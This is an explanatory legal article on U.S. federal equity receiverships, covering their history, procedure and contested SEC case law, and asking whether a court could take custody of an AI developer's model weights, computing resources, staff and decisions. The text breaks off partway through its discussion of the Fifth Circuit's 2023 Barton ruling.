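# Federal equity receiverships over non-bank companies, and whether one could place an AI developer in court custody

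## What an equity receivership is and how one begins

In a federal equity receivership, a United States judge takes control of a company or other property from the people who run it and gives it to a receiver. The receiver is a neutral person, appointed by the court, who stays in control while a lawsuit proceeds and answers to the judge. The best-known user of the procedure is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment markets, which asks for receivers mainly in fraud cases, such as the 2009 case against the Stanford Financial group. The procedure rests on the court's equity power, which is its general power to issue orders that justice requires, and not on the bankruptcy or banking statutes.

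Federal judges treat the power as settled. Critics argue that it covers only property tied to a wrong, or that Congress never granted it for such cases. Their dispute bears on the newer question of whether a court could use the same procedure to take custody of a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI), including one that pays its debts and has cheated no investor but is accused of endangering the public.

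### Equity and the receiver's job

Equity is a body of law that developed in the English Court of Chancery, which could order a person to do something or to stop doing it. The common-law courts mostly awarded money after a harm had happened. American federal judges inherited both powers and since 1938 have used them in a single form of lawsuit, so a "court of equity" today is an ordinary federal judge using the power to give orders.

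Courts of chancery have long appointed receivers to protect disputed property during a lawsuit, because the final judgment is worth nothing if the property disappears first. In *The people's welfare and the origins of corporate reorganization*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen quotes nineteenth-century treatises that defined a receiver as "an indifferent person between the parties", where "indifferent" means impartial. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, a receiver generally takes legal control of the company's assets, brings claims on its behalf and eventually distributes what is left to investors and creditors. The company continues to exist under the receiver's control and keeps its contracts, its debts and its right to sue.

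Several other legal devices resemble an equity receivership. An injunction orders a company to do or stop doing something and leaves its managers to carry out the order. In 1898 the Supreme Court said that lawyers commonly understood injunctions and receiverships to be "entirely independent." An asset freeze forbids a defendant to move or spend property but also leaves management in place. A monitor watches a company and reports on it but does not run it. A bankruptcy trustee works under the detailed Bankruptcy Code and has some powers that a receiver may lack, such as the power to reject contracts that neither side has finished performing. A bank receiver, usually the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, takes over a failed bank under the banking statutes, normally on a regulator's decision and without a judge.

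In practice, the main alternative to a receivership is often an asset freeze, and a recent Texas case shows where a freeze falls short. The SEC accused Timothy Barton, a property developer, of defrauding more than 100 investors of over $26 million. According to the SEC's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition*, filed in the Supreme Court in February 2026, investors' money had gone into a hotel and apartment complexes that were burdened by debts and liens and at risk of foreclosure. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, upheld a receivership in April 2025. It reasoned that no milder remedy would keep the assets away from Barton while also stopping other people's lawsuits and providing active management. Freezing a bank balance preserves its value, but a hotel loses value if it is only partly managed. An AI developer is much more like the hotel, because someone has to keep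 serving its customers and guarding its systems.

### From chancery to the railroads and the SEC

English chancery judges appointed receivers during the reign of Elizabeth I, and the first American federal courts adopted the practice. In 1877 the Supreme Court wrote that the power to appoint receivers was not open to serious dispute.

Railroads changed the scale of equity receiverships and, to some extent, their purpose. A railroad that could not pay its debts was worth far more whole than in pieces. When the Munroe Railway Company of Georgia failed in 1845, the company itself asked for a receiver over its hundred or so miles of line, and the Georgia Supreme Court upheld the appointment in 1851. Judge Lumpkin asked what would have become of the road if creditors had each seized and sold their own stretch of it in six counties. He counted the legislature's purpose in chartering the line among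 the interests the court had to protect.

The most famous of these cases came in May 1884, when the Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway told a federal court it was insolvent and, as the U.S. Supreme Court later described it, asked the court to take its property and administer it as a whole. No creditor was before the judge. One of the two receivers, Solon Humphreys, was a director and former president of the company. D. H. Chamberlain, a lawyer who had fought the receivership in court and lost, attacked it in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1896, arguing that the debtor had made the request, the receivers were not disinterested, and the creditors' interests had not come first. Hansen argues that none of this was new. He cites a count of 150 railroad receiverships between 1870 and 1898. Judges appointed company insiders in 138 of them, including the railroad's own president in 80.

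Daggett (1908), in his history of railroad reorganization, reported that the courts took over more than 27,000 miles of railroad line in 1893 alone, with a capitalization of almost $2 billion. A year later, receivers held a fifth of the country's railroad mileage.

Judge Samuel Treat's argument for the Wabash order is the closest this history comes to a receivership for public safety. He held that the railroad's first obligation was to the government that had granted its franchise, and that this obligation included running a road "safe to life". If the company could not meet it, a court could compel the best performance available. Chamberlain, the sharpest critic of the practice, thought this was no business of a court unless the parties or the state made a proper application. The precedent is narrow, because the Wabash was insolvent and held a franchise unlike anything an AI developer has.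 Hansen also found that judges refused to extend the same treatment to companies outside the railroad industry, because railroads owed the public a special duty.

In the 1930s Congress wrote the railroad procedures into the Bankruptcy Act. The SEC, which Congress created in the same decade after the crash of 1929, began using the older equity receivership in its own cases. The Fifth Circuit explained in *Zacarias v. Stanford International Bank, Limited* (2019) that when Congress gave federal courts jurisdiction over the agency's "suits in equity", it also gave them the use of the traditional receivership. The SEC's cases reversed the railroad pattern, because a regulator asked for the receiver, usually against the company's wishes, in order to remove its managers.

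### The steps of a regulator's case

A lawsuit must come before a receivership, which "is not a cause of action in itself", as the lawyer Jared Perez writes in the National Law Review's *A Practical Guide to Federal Equity Receiverships* (2026). The agency must accuse someone of breaking a law and then show why it needs so drastic a remedy. *SEC v. Byers* (Brown, 2012), a comment on a New York case, describes an example. On August 11, 2008, the SEC filed a complaint against Steven Byers, Joseph Shereshevsky and affiliates of their firm, Wextrust Capital. It alleged a Ponzi scheme, in which the operators pay earlier investors with later investors' money. The case involved more than 240 affiliated entities, with holdings that ranged from real estate to South African diamond mines, and investors had allegedly lost about $255 million.

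An agency usually asks for a temporary restraining order when it files the complaint. The judge may grant the order ex parte, after hearing only the agency, so that the defendant has no time to hide assets. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the agency must show with sworn facts that irreparable harm will occur before the defendant can be heard, and its lawyer must explain why the defendant should not be warned. The order expires after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it once for good cause or the defendant agrees to more time. The defendant can ask the judge to dissolve it on two days' notice. A private plaintiff would have to post security to cover the damage a wrongful order might cause, but a federal agency does not.

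The restraining order commonly includes an asset freeze, and the judge may appoint the receiver at the same time or soon after. In the Wextrust case, the judge issued the restraining order on the day of the complaint, appointed a receiver, and replaced the temporary order with a longer-lasting preliminary injunction on October 24, about ten weeks later. Rule 65 limits how long the restraining order can last, but Rule 66, which covers receivers, sets no time limit, and a receiver stays until the judge ends the appointment.

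When deciding whether to appoint a receiver, judges weigh the evidence of misconduct, the risk that assets will vanish, the adequacy of lesser remedies, the agency's chances of winning and the harm to each side. If they appoint one, the receivership order sets out which entities and property the receiver controls and what powers he has. No comprehensive federal code on receiverships exists, so the order serves as what the National Law Review calls the "operating manual". Depending on how broad the order is, a receiver may do little more than collect the rents of one building and keep up its insurance, or he may hire accountants, investigate old transactions and run dozens of companies.

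The receiver or the agency then serves copies of the order on the company's offices, its banks and anyone else who holds its property. Service matters because, under Rule 65, an injunction binds only the parties, their officers, employees and lawyers, and others who act in concert with them, and only if they have actual notice of it. A bank that hasn't heard of a freeze can honor a transfer in good faith. The receiver also secures the premises and records, blocks the accounts and begins an inventory of what the company owns and owes. All the property and records under the receiver's control make up the receivership estate. The *Receivership Sourcebook*, a practitioners' manual, lists active businesses, undeveloped land, artwork, sports memorabilia and jet airplanes among the property found in such estates, often in several states and quite commonly overseas.

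Meanwhile, a litigation stay stops everyone else from pursuing the property. The Wextrust order forbade anyone, including creditors, to file lawsuits, liens or bankruptcy cases that would affect it. The usual reason, as the Fifth Circuit explains, is that each investor has an incentive to sue alone and early in the hope of full recovery, but if all of them do so, the latecomers get nothing and the lawsuits use up the assets. Some Wextrust creditors wanted to force the companies into bankruptcy instead. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled against them in June 2010, although the trial judge had allowed an exception for anyone who could show that a bankruptcy would benefit the estate. Brown thinks the ruling was wrong because it let a judge sell off a group of companies without the protections Congress wrote for creditors in the Bankruptcy Code. His complaint applies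 well beyond that case, since the flexibility that makes a receivership quick also leaves the people affected by it with fewer fixed rights.

The claims process comes next. In the Stanford case, the court gave investors 120 days to submit proof of what the companies owed them, told the receiver to advertise the deadline in newspapers from New York to Antigua, and barred late claims against the estate. The receiver checks the claims, sells assets where necessary and proposes a distribution plan, which the judge may approve only if it is fair and reasonable. Judges often favor paying investors in proportion to their net losses. In July 2009, eleven months after the complaint, the Wextrust judge approved a liquidation plan.

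Receiverships in fraud cases commonly end in liquidation, but the procedure does not require it. A receiver may keep a business running for as long as its value depends on proper operation. When the work is finished, the receiver files a final account and the judge discharges the receiver. Under Rule 66, only a court order can dismiss a lawsuit once a receiver is in place, so a company and an agency that had settled privately would still need the judge to release the company.

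### Who proposes, chooses and pays

The agency may propose several names, but the judge chooses the receiver. In Barton's case, the judge appointed someone other than the SEC's candidate. The agency cannot install one of its own officials, because 28 U.S.C. § 958 bars federal officeholders and employees from serving as receivers in federal court. Judges usually appoint a lawyer or accountant in private practice.

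The receiver is generally paid out of the estate, so the company ordinarily bears the cost of its own receivership. The receiver submits itemized bills, the agency and other interested parties may object, and the judge sets the amount. The receiver owes duties to the court and to everyone with a stake in the property. The SEC tells investors that the receiver is an officer of the court, not an SEC employee. A government that obtains a receivership has therefore put the company under a judge's control and, like any other party, must go back to the judge if it wants the receiver to do something different.

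### The procedural rules

The main instruction in Rule 66 is that receivers must administer estates according to the historical practice of the federal courts or a local rule. Lawyers still argue about nineteenth-century railroad receiverships because the rule makes that older practice part of present law.

A federal judge's authority over property normally stops at the edge of his own district, one of 94 in the country. Under section 754 of Title 28, *Receivers of property in different districts*, a receiver who posts whatever bond the court requires gains complete control of the property in every district. To keep that control, he must file copies of the complaint and the appointment order in the federal court of each district where property lies, within ten days of his appointment. If he misses a district, he loses control of the property there. Before Congress revised the law in 1948,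 a receiver who missed one filing lost control of all property outside the state where the suit had begun.

Courts have relaxed the deadline further. Most let a receiver who misses it obtain a new order confirming his appointment, which starts a fresh ten days. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Equity Service Corp* (1980), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia allowed a late filing to restore control where the delay had harmed nobody's rights. A companion provision, *Process and orders affecting property in different districts* (2019), lets the court's legal papers take effect in all these districts as if they were one. A receiver over a company with data centers in five states therefore has little paperwork to do. Neither section helps with property abroad, where the receiver depends on foreign law.

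Section 959 lets people sue a receiver without the appointing court's permission over his acts in running a business, so a customer whom the company injures during the receivership can still go to court. Most other suits against a receiver generally require that court's permission first, under a rule called the Barton doctrine, after an older Supreme Court case unrelated to Timothy Barton. Section 959 also requires a receiver to manage the property according to the valid laws of the state where it is located, just as its owner would have to. A federal receiver running a factory must therefore meet the state's pollution limits, and one running an AI developer would have to follow the state's rules on AI.

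The last of these provisions is section 1292(a) of Title 28 of the U.S. Code. Ordinarily, a losing party in federal court must wait for the final judgment before it can appeal, which may take years. Section 1292(a) makes an exception for injunctions, orders that appoint a receiver, and refusals to wind up a receivership. In 2022, the Eleventh Circuit called the last two "front-end" and "back-end" orders. Barton won his first appeal, and the Fifth Circuit threw out an order that had covered every company he controlled. The trial judge then issued a new order over 54 of the 82 entities that the SEC had named, and that order survived. An appeal does not automatically suspend a receivership order, so the displaced managers normally remain out of their positions until the higher court decides.

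### Why the device bears on AI developers

A receivership could give a government control of an AI developer without a declared emergency or a new agency. An existing agency files suit under an existing law, and a sitting judge can sign the first orders the same day. The judge would have to write a less familiar order, because custody of an AI developer means control, under the court's supervision, of its model weights, computing resources, staff and decisions. The model weights are the learned numbers, often many billions, that make up a trained AI system. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the system, so custody has to reach every copy. The computing resources are the chips and data centers, owned or rented, on which the developer trains and runs its models. The staff are the researchers, engineers and security people who know how to operate and change the systems. A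 court can forbid them to interfere but cannot make them stay. The decisions are the choices about what to train, what to release and to whom, and when to switch a system off. A receiver has only the powers that the order grants, so the standard order for a fraud case, written for assets such as bank accounts and real estate, might leave out some of what custody of an AI developer requires.

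## The case that courts already have the power

The SEC, the Justice Department and most federal appeals courts hold that a judge can put a company under a receiver at the SEC's request without new legislation from Congress. The fullest recent statement of this view is the February 2026 brief in which the Justice Department, representing the SEC, asked the Supreme Court not to hear Timothy Barton's appeal. Barton conceded that the appeals courts do not disagree about the source of the authority. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Timothy Barton, Petitioner v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2025) shows that the justices declined to hear the appeal on March 30, 2026, and refused to reconsider in May. A refusal leaves the lower court's ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning. The justices also had a simple reason to refuse, since Barton had not argued in either of his earlier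 appeals that the SEC lacked the authority.

### From chancery to section 21(d)(5)

The SEC first argues from history. In 1999 the Supreme Court said that federal courts may grant the kinds of relief that courts of equity traditionally gave when the states ratified the Constitution. By ratification, English judges had been appointing receivers for about two centuries. In 1927 the Court traced the appointment of receivers to a court's general equity powers, and in 1935 it described a receivership as "a means to reach some legitimate end". The 1935 wording supports the power but limits it to cases where the receivership serves some other lawful goal in the lawsuit.

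Because history alone does not settle which remedies a judge may use when a regulator sues under a modern statute, supporters of the power rely on a presumption about what Congress intends when it asks a court of equity to enforce a law. *Brief of Securities Law Professors as Amici Curiae in Support of Respondent* (Nagy and Wallace, 2020) traces the presumption to *Porter v. Warner Holding Co.* (1946). Congress had capped rents in 1942 and allowed the government to ask a court for an injunction, a restraining order or an "other order". The government wanted a landlord to refund excess rent, and the landlord objected that Congress had not mentioned refunds. The Supreme Court ruled that a judge has all of the court's equitable powers unless Congress provides otherwise, and that those powers are broader when the public interest is at stake than in a private dispute. The dissenting justices accepted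 the presumption and disagreed only about whether this law had displaced it. In 1960 the Court applied the same reasoning to a labor law and let a judge award lost wages to workers whose employer had unlawfully fired them.

Congress has also written rules for federal receivers, including rules on property in other districts, lawsuits against receivers and early appeals. The SEC treats these rules as recognition of the power. They are weaker evidence than the presumption because they govern receivers in every kind of federal case and do not mention the SEC.

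For most of its history the SEC had little else to rely on. *SEC Receivers and the Presumption of Innocence*, a 2011 law journal article critical of receivers, accepts that the practice of appointing them was well established, but finds much less statutory support for it than for injunctions. Congress added some support in 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created section 21(d)(5) of the Securities Exchange Act. That section lets the SEC ask a judge for "any equitable relief that may be appropriate or necessary for the benefit of investors", and lets the judge grant it.

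Congress did not define "equitable relief," but in *Liu v. SEC* (2020) the Supreme Court read the term to cover the categories of relief that were typically available in equity. Receivers belong to those categories, so it follows, as the SEC concludes, that Congress has authorized them by statute. *Liu* concerned disgorgement, an order to give up the profits of a wrong, and receivers are in one respect an easier case. Justice Clarence Thomas has written that disgorgement has no basis in historical practice and that lower courts created it in the 1970s, whereas courts were appointing receivers centuries earlier.

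### Statutory and residual authority

Some judges hold that they would not need section 21(d)(5). The statement the SEC now quotes comes from the Eleventh Circuit's *Securities & Exchange Commission v. L.M.E. 2017 Family Trust* (2022), better known as *Complete Business Solutions Group*. In July 2020 the SEC sued a lender that did business as Par Funding, alleging that its controllers had sold unregistered securities to finance opportunistic loans to small businesses. The trial judge appointed a receiver and soon gave him every power that the officers, directors and managers had held. In October the judge expanded the receivership to include a family trust and real estate that had received investors' money.

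The defendants appealed the expansion of the receivership, but the Eleventh Circuit dismissed the appeal, holding that the exception for early appeals does not cover an order that widens an existing receiver's control. A judge could therefore place one part of an AI developer in receivership and extend the receivership to its affiliates before an appeals court reviewed the extension.

The court remarked in passing that the trial judge had "both statutory and residual equitable authority" to set up the receivership. The statutory authority comes from section 21(d)(5). Residual authority is the inherent power of a court of equity once a proper case is before it. If a later court read section 21(d)(5) narrowly, a judge could still rely on this older power.

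The remark carries less weight than its frequent quotation implies. The court made it while explaining why the trial judge did not need the All Writs Act, which lets courts protect jurisdiction they already have. The defendants had suggested that the order was really an injunction under that Act, and their complaint was that they had not had a proper hearing. The judges also left out "for the benefit of investors" when they quoted section 21(d)(5).

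### The decisions behind the practice

The residual authority rests mainly on decisions from before 2002. The SEC cites *Deckert v. Independence Shares Corp.* (1940) as recognition of the power to appoint receivers under the securities laws, but the case supports the point only indirectly. The plaintiffs were buyers of an investment, not the SEC. They asked for a receiver to liquidate the insolvent seller and an injunction to stop a trustee from moving the assets, but the order before the U.S. Supreme Court was the injunction.

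The SEC sued the Los Angeles Trust Deed & Mortgage Exchange and related firms, which dealt in second mortgages. According to the Southern District of California's judgment in *Securities & Exch. Com'n v. Los Angeles Trust D. & M. Exch* (1960), the trial judge issued a permanent injunction and appointed a receiver after a full trial. The Ninth Circuit held that year that a court of equity could appoint a receiver to keep the assets in place until the firms could comply with the law, or until creditors could prove by ordinary methods that the firms were insolvent. This is a modest version of the power, because the judge had already found violations and the receiver was to hold the property only until one of those conditions was met.

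In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Simmons & Co. Inc* (1961), Judge Weinfeld of the Southern District of New York relied on the ruling. An insolvent broker had taken $42,000 of stock from six customers' accounts for its own use. It objected that Congress had authorized the SEC to ask only for injunctions. Weinfeld agreed that the statute did not mention receivers but appointed one anyway, citing the presumption that the Supreme Court had applied in the labor case a year earlier. He thought the suit had a general purpose of protecting the public from further violations and a specific purpose of protecting people the broker had already injured.

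The best-known test comes from the Fifth Circuit's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. First Financial Group of Texas* (1981). First Financial had sold five institutions packages of student loans with a face value of about $9 million and promised to buy them back at a profit. It defaulted, and the loans had never gone into safekeeping as promised. The trial judge issued a preliminary injunction and appointed a temporary receiver twelve days later. The Fifth Circuit upheld the appointment on a prima facie showing of fraud and mismanagement, meaning enough evidence to prove both if nobody rebuts it. The test does not separately require proof that milder remedies would fail.

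The Fifth Circuit took this wording from *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Keller Corporation*, a 1963 Seventh Circuit decision. The judges found it hardly conceivable that managers under an injunction for fraud should go on running a company for the benefit of their victims. They said the showing was enough even "absent insolvency", which removes one obstacle to a case against a solvent AI developer. But *Keller* is imperfect support for a general power, because the SEC had asked for the receiver under a specific section of the Investment Company Act of 1940. In Barton's first appeal, the Fifth Circuit (2023) limited the lighter test to cases in which the SEC has already won an injunction. In other cases, the agency must meet the stricter Netsphere test and show that milder remedies are inadequate.

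In *First Financial*, the trial judge told the receiver to prevent further violations of the securities laws as well as guard money. The Fifth Circuit justified the appointment as protection for "the public welfare and especially the interests of those who invested". It also ruled that a bankruptcy petition filed against the company five days before the appointment did not bar it. A bankruptcy filing normally halts other proceedings against the company, but Congress made an exception for government suits that enforce regulatory law. The court noted that one purpose of the exception is to let agencies protect public health and safety. The bankruptcy court could still suspend the receivership if it threatened the estate, and a bankruptcy trustee could ordinarily claim the property from the receiver.

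### Control over people outside the case

A receiver is of limited use if outsiders can take the property from him. The Ninth Circuit's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Walter Wencke* (1980) allowed judges to restrain such outsiders too. Wencke and an associate gained control of a company called Sun Fruit by fraud in 1972, and Wencke then moved most of its assets into his own businesses. To hide the looting, he got a Nevada court to appoint him Sun Fruit's receiver. The SEC sued in 1976, and a federal judge in California eventually put Sun Fruit and many of Wencke's other businesses under an independent receiver.

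Sun Fruit held the lease on a motel. Superior Motels, which owned the lease's original rights, had no known connection with the fraud and had already won a state court judgment for possession. The federal judge's litigation stay prevented it from enforcing that judgment, although it was not a party to the SEC's case. Judge Kennedy wrote for the Ninth Circuit that such a stay can bind anyone who has notice of it. An ordinary injunction depends on the court's authority over the parties, but this stay also rested on the court's control of the property. He added that the power to impose a receivership "does not in the first instance depend on a statutory grant of power".

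Under the court's conditions, an outsider can ask the judge for permission to go ahead despite the stay. The judge must then weigh the receiver's need for time against the harm to the outsider and the strength of its claim. The receiver's need matters most at the start, when he is still learning how the companies fit together. More than two years had passed since the judge refused Superior Motels' request, so the Ninth Circuit told the judge to reconsider whether the stay was still justified and whether Superior needed a bond as security.

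The order in *Wencke* also forbade anyone to cancel or terminate a lease, loan or other agreement with the companies in receivership. The appeal concerned Superior's lawsuit and did not test that clause separately. In a receivership over an AI developer, a similar clause could stop a cloud provider from cutting off the computing resources the models run on, at least until the judge had heard from both sides.

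Later courts have built on the decision. In the Stanford case, the Fifth Circuit called a judge's broad authority to issue such stays "axiomatic" and extended it to arbitration, the private procedure that many contracts require instead of a lawsuit. Between them, *First Financial* and *Wencke* cite supporting decisions from eight federal appeals courts, including their own. This agreement is the SEC's best evidence for residual authority, but much of it consists of courts citing one another, and the Supreme Court has never reviewed the question in an SEC receivership.

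### How Congress wrote the power for other agencies

Congress has sometimes explicitly authorized receivers. The SEC points to statutes that let courts appoint them for small business investment companies and rural business investment companies. Section 6c of the Commodity Exchange Act has a similar provision for cases brought by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives. A judge who has heard only the CFTC's side may appoint a temporary receiver to carry out an asset freeze and perform any other duties the judge considers appropriate.

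The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal consumer finance laws, has broader but less specific language. The Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 lets a court grant "any appropriate legal or equitable relief" for a violation. The Act's examples of relief include restitution and limits on a company's activities, but not receivers. The CFPB therefore has to argue, as the SEC does, that the general words cover this traditional remedy. It has one advantage over the SEC, because the Act does not require the relief to benefit investors or any other named group.

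The CFTC's provision would make a dispute like Barton's much harder to start, since a judge can point to the word "receiver" in the statute. Critics of the SEC can also argue from it that Congress names receivers when it wants them. Supporters answer that under *Porter*, a judge keeps the traditional remedies when Congress doesn't mention them. The courts of the period saw no great difference between the agencies. In *First Financial*, the Fifth Circuit listed a 1978 CFTC case alongside SEC cases to support the same equitable remedy.

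### The Supreme Court's 2026 decision on disgorgement

About two months after it turned Barton away, the Supreme Court returned to section 21(d)(5) in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). Ongkaruck Sripetch had run fraudulent schemes involving at least 20 companies with very cheap shares, and the SEC wanted more than $4.1 million of his gains. He argued that the agency first had to prove that investors had lost money. The Court unanimously rejected that argument. Justice Neil Gorsuch relied on old cases in which a wrongdoer had to hand over his profits although the victim had lost nothing. In one, a man opened a cave to tourists even though about a third of it lay under his neighbor's land. The neighbor could not enter the cave from his own property, but the court gave him a third of the profits.

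The justices did not mention receivers, so *Sripetch* is not a ruling on them, but its method favors the SEC. The Court again looked to the traditional practice of equity to decide what the agency could obtain, and courts of equity have long appointed receivers. The result may also help the SEC, because an investor can now qualify as a victim without having lost anything, and judges often appoint a receiver to preserve money for a later disgorgement order. If an AI developer misled its investors about a serious safety failure while its shares kept rising, the SEC would not have to wait for the price to fall before seeking disgorgement and asking for a receiver to protect the money.

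Such a claim would still be limited. The SEC conceded in *Sripetch* that disgorgement covers only the net profits the violation caused. A judge might reasonably doubt that a claim for a few million dollars justifies taking control of a company worth billions. Gorsuch also warned the agency's lawyer at the hearing that a party seeking an equitable remedy has "got to behave", according to Bloomberg Tax's *What the SEC Gave Up to Win Its Supreme Court Disgorgement Case*.

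A receivership can depend closely on the final remedy, as an earlier case outside securities law shows. In November 2021 the Eleventh Circuit lifted a receivership that the Federal Trade Commission had obtained, according to Orrick's *11th Circuit lifts a receivership and asset freeze of $85 million* (2021). The Supreme Court had ruled in April 2021 that the statute behind the suit did not allow monetary relief. The title of Proskauer's commentary, *Without equitable monetary relief no need for asset freeze or receivership*, gives the reason. The court did not need a receiver to preserve money it could not award. Anyone who wants a receiver for an AI developer on safety grounds would need a different purpose, such as preventing further violations.

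### The words "for the benefit of investors"

Section 21(d)(5) lets a judge order any traditional equitable remedy that investors need. But the Supreme Court has treated the reference to investors as a limit. In *Liu*, it relied partly on that reference when it held that the SEC must return a wrongdoer's gains to the people he wronged and may not routinely send them to the Treasury. The same limit applies to receivers appointed under the section, so a judge would have to explain how the appointment helps investors.

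In most fraud cases it is easy to explain how a receivership protects investors, because the receiver guards property that will go back to them. It is harder if the SEC accuses an AI developer of hiding dangerous test results from its shareholders. A receiver could plausibly protect those shareholders by securing the records, removing executives who lied and preventing more false statements. If the receiver also withdrew the company's most profitable model because it endangered the public, the SEC could argue that this spared investors from ruinous lawsuits. But if the danger fell mainly on outsiders who could never sue successfully, the withdrawal would cost investors money and the argument would fail.

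Residual authority does not contain the phrase, and the reference to "public welfare" in *First Financial* leaves some room for interests besides those of investors. But that authority still depends on a violation of the law that the SEC is enforcing. In *Wencke*, the Ninth Circuit said the SEC's intervention ultimately aimed to protect innocent shareholders and strengthen confidence in the securities markets. Securities fraud consists largely of deception, which an honest disclosure can end. If an AI developer told its investors the whole truth about a dangerous model, it would no longer be deceiving them, but the model would be just as dangerous.

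The presumption from *Porter* reaches beyond securities law because it applies whenever Congress asks a court of equity to enforce a statute. Nagy and Wallace cite a 1990 antitrust case in which the Supreme Court held that judges could order a company to divest a business, although the statute referred only to proceedings in equity to prevent and restrain violations. The remedy served competition because that was the law's purpose. By the same reasoning, a court could appoint a receiver to protect the public from an AI system if Congress had outlawed the dangerous conduct itself and allowed an agency to sue in equity to stop it.

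## The case that receivers may take only property tied to a wrong

Under a narrower view, federal judges may appoint receivers only to hold disputed property until the judge decides who should have it. A judge who wants to control how a person or company behaves would have to use other means, such as an injunction backed by fines. The Fifth Circuit has developed this view furthest, beginning with a case about internet domain names.

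### Netsphere and the three conditions

Jeffrey Baron and Munish Krishan ran a joint venture that owned and sold domain names. After at least seven lawsuits, they settled in 2009, but Krishan and his company Netsphere soon went back to court to enforce the settlement. The Fifth Circuit's *Netsphere, Inc. v. Baron* (2012) describes how Baron kept hiring and firing lawyers, often without paying them. This delayed the case, and the unpaid lawyers filed claims in the bankruptcy of one of his companies. The bankruptcy trustee's lawyer counted 45 of them.

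In November 2010 the trustee asked for a receiver over Baron himself, and the trial judge signed the order the same day without hearing from him. The receiver could take Baron's phone and computers and redirect his mail. Baron had to hand over his bank accounts and the keys to his home, and he had to ask the receiver for money for medical care.

Two years later the Fifth Circuit vacated the order. The judges agreed that Baron had made the case very difficult to manage, but they found no authority for using a receiver to control a troublesome litigant. The lawsuit concerned domain names, and nobody had shown that Baron failed to transfer them. His home, savings and other companies were not part of the dispute. The judges relied on a 1931 decision of their own court. In that case, a bondholder claimed an interest in one series of bonds, and the trial judge also put five other series into receivership.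 The appeals court held that the trial judge had no jurisdiction over those five.

*Netsphere* also set out the three conditions now known as the Netsphere test. A judge may appoint a receiver only if:

- there is a clear necessity to protect a party's interest in property;
- legal remedies and less drastic equitable ones are inadequate; and
- the benefits of the receivership outweigh its burdens on the people affected.

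The first condition matters most to the narrower view because it makes property the reason for appointing a receiver, so misconduct supports an appointment only if it threatens that property.

The best argument for this limit is that judges already have other ways to deal with disobedience. The trial judge could have fined or jailed Baron for contempt of court, or made him choose between keeping one lawyer and representing himself. But contempt requires that the person has broken a specific order, and the lawyers defending the receivership seemed to concede on appeal that the judge had never issued one. He had only admonished Baron at hearings. The receivership therefore let the judge take control of Baron's life without first specifying what Baron must not do.

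Courts have sometimes appointed receivers to control conduct. The Fifth Circuit acknowledged two examples, a high school that had defied desegregation orders and a prison system with unlawful health care. It distinguished them from Baron's case because such receiverships generally make government bodies comply with court orders, whereas Baron was a private citizen.

Securities cases were harder to distinguish. The judges wrote that when a company breaks SEC rules, "the corporate assets are the underlying subject matter of the dispute". Read literally, that sentence lets a receiver take an entire company whenever the SEC sues it. The narrower view would then do little to limit receivers in the cases where they are most common.

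### The limit on freezing assets before judgment

*Netsphere* drew part of its reasoning from *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo, S. A. v. Alliance Bond Fund, Inc.* (1999), a Supreme Court case about asset freezes. Investment funds had bought a Mexican holding company's unsecured notes, which are loans that give the lender no claim on any particular asset. When the company got into financial trouble and missed an interest payment, the funds sued for the full amount. The trial judge issued an injunction to stop the company from transferring assets in the meantime. As Justice Ginsburg noted in her dissent, he had found that the funds were almost certain to win and might be unable to collect without the injunction.

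The Supreme Court still ruled against the funds. It held that a federal judge cannot freeze a defendant's assets before judgment when the plaintiff seeks only money damages and claims no lien or other equitable interest in those assets. Courts of equity had traditionally refused to interfere with a debtor's use of his property at the request of a creditor who had not yet won a judgment. Otherwise, anyone with a claim for money could tie up a defendant's property before proving the claim.

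The Court had given the same warning in 1945, in the government's antitrust suit against the diamond company De Beers. The government had obtained a freeze on the company's American assets, arguing that nothing else would make it comply with later court orders. The Court held that the freeze went too far. The De Beers decision is especially useful to critics of regulators' receiverships because the plaintiff was the government, not a private creditor.

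If a judge may not freeze unrelated property, it is hard to see how he could take the more drastic step of giving it to a receiver. The Fifth Circuit said in *Netsphere* that the principle "applies with equal force to receiverships".

The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents* backed the investors in 1999. The government's side lost, but the SEC now cites the ruling when it argues that judges may still use equity's traditional remedies, including receivers.

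The government's second answer comes from the *Grupo Mexicano* opinion itself. The Court distinguished *Deckert* because the buyers in that case sought equitable remedies, canceling a purchase and recovering their money, rather than damages. The SEC usually asks for disgorgement, which *Liu* treated as equitable, so most of its fraud cases resemble *Deckert* more than *Grupo Mexicano*. Simpson Thacher's July 1999 client memo, *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo, S.A. v. Alliance Bond Fund, Inc*, likewise described the ruling as one about private creditors who sue for money judgments.

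These answers are persuasive on whether a judge may appoint a receiver in an SEC case, but they do not settle how much the receiver may take. A claim for the return of investors' money covers that money and perhaps what it bought, so it does not explain why a receiver should control a company the money never reached. A claim for a fine is an even weaker ground for holding property in advance, since it seeks money rather than any particular asset.

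### Barton's first appeal

In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Barton* (2023), the Fifth Circuit had to decide how far an SEC receivership could extend. Timothy Barton and two partners set up nine companies, each meant to buy a particular piece of land with loans from investors in China. According to the SEC's allegations, as the court summarized them, the companies raised about $26.3 million between 2017 and 2019. Only two of the nine bought the land described in their contracts, for a total of $2.6 million. About $23.7 million allegedly went to other uses, including Barton's personal expenses, payments to earlier investors, political contributions and unrelated real estate.

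The SEC sued Barton in September 2022. On October 18 the trial judge put every company that Barton directly or indirectly controlled under a receiver. The receiver soon reported more than a hundred others, and the judge added 126 of them to the order by name. The SEC had not traced investors' money to all of these companies. It argued that Barton had mixed the funds so extensively that his control of a company could stand in for tracing.

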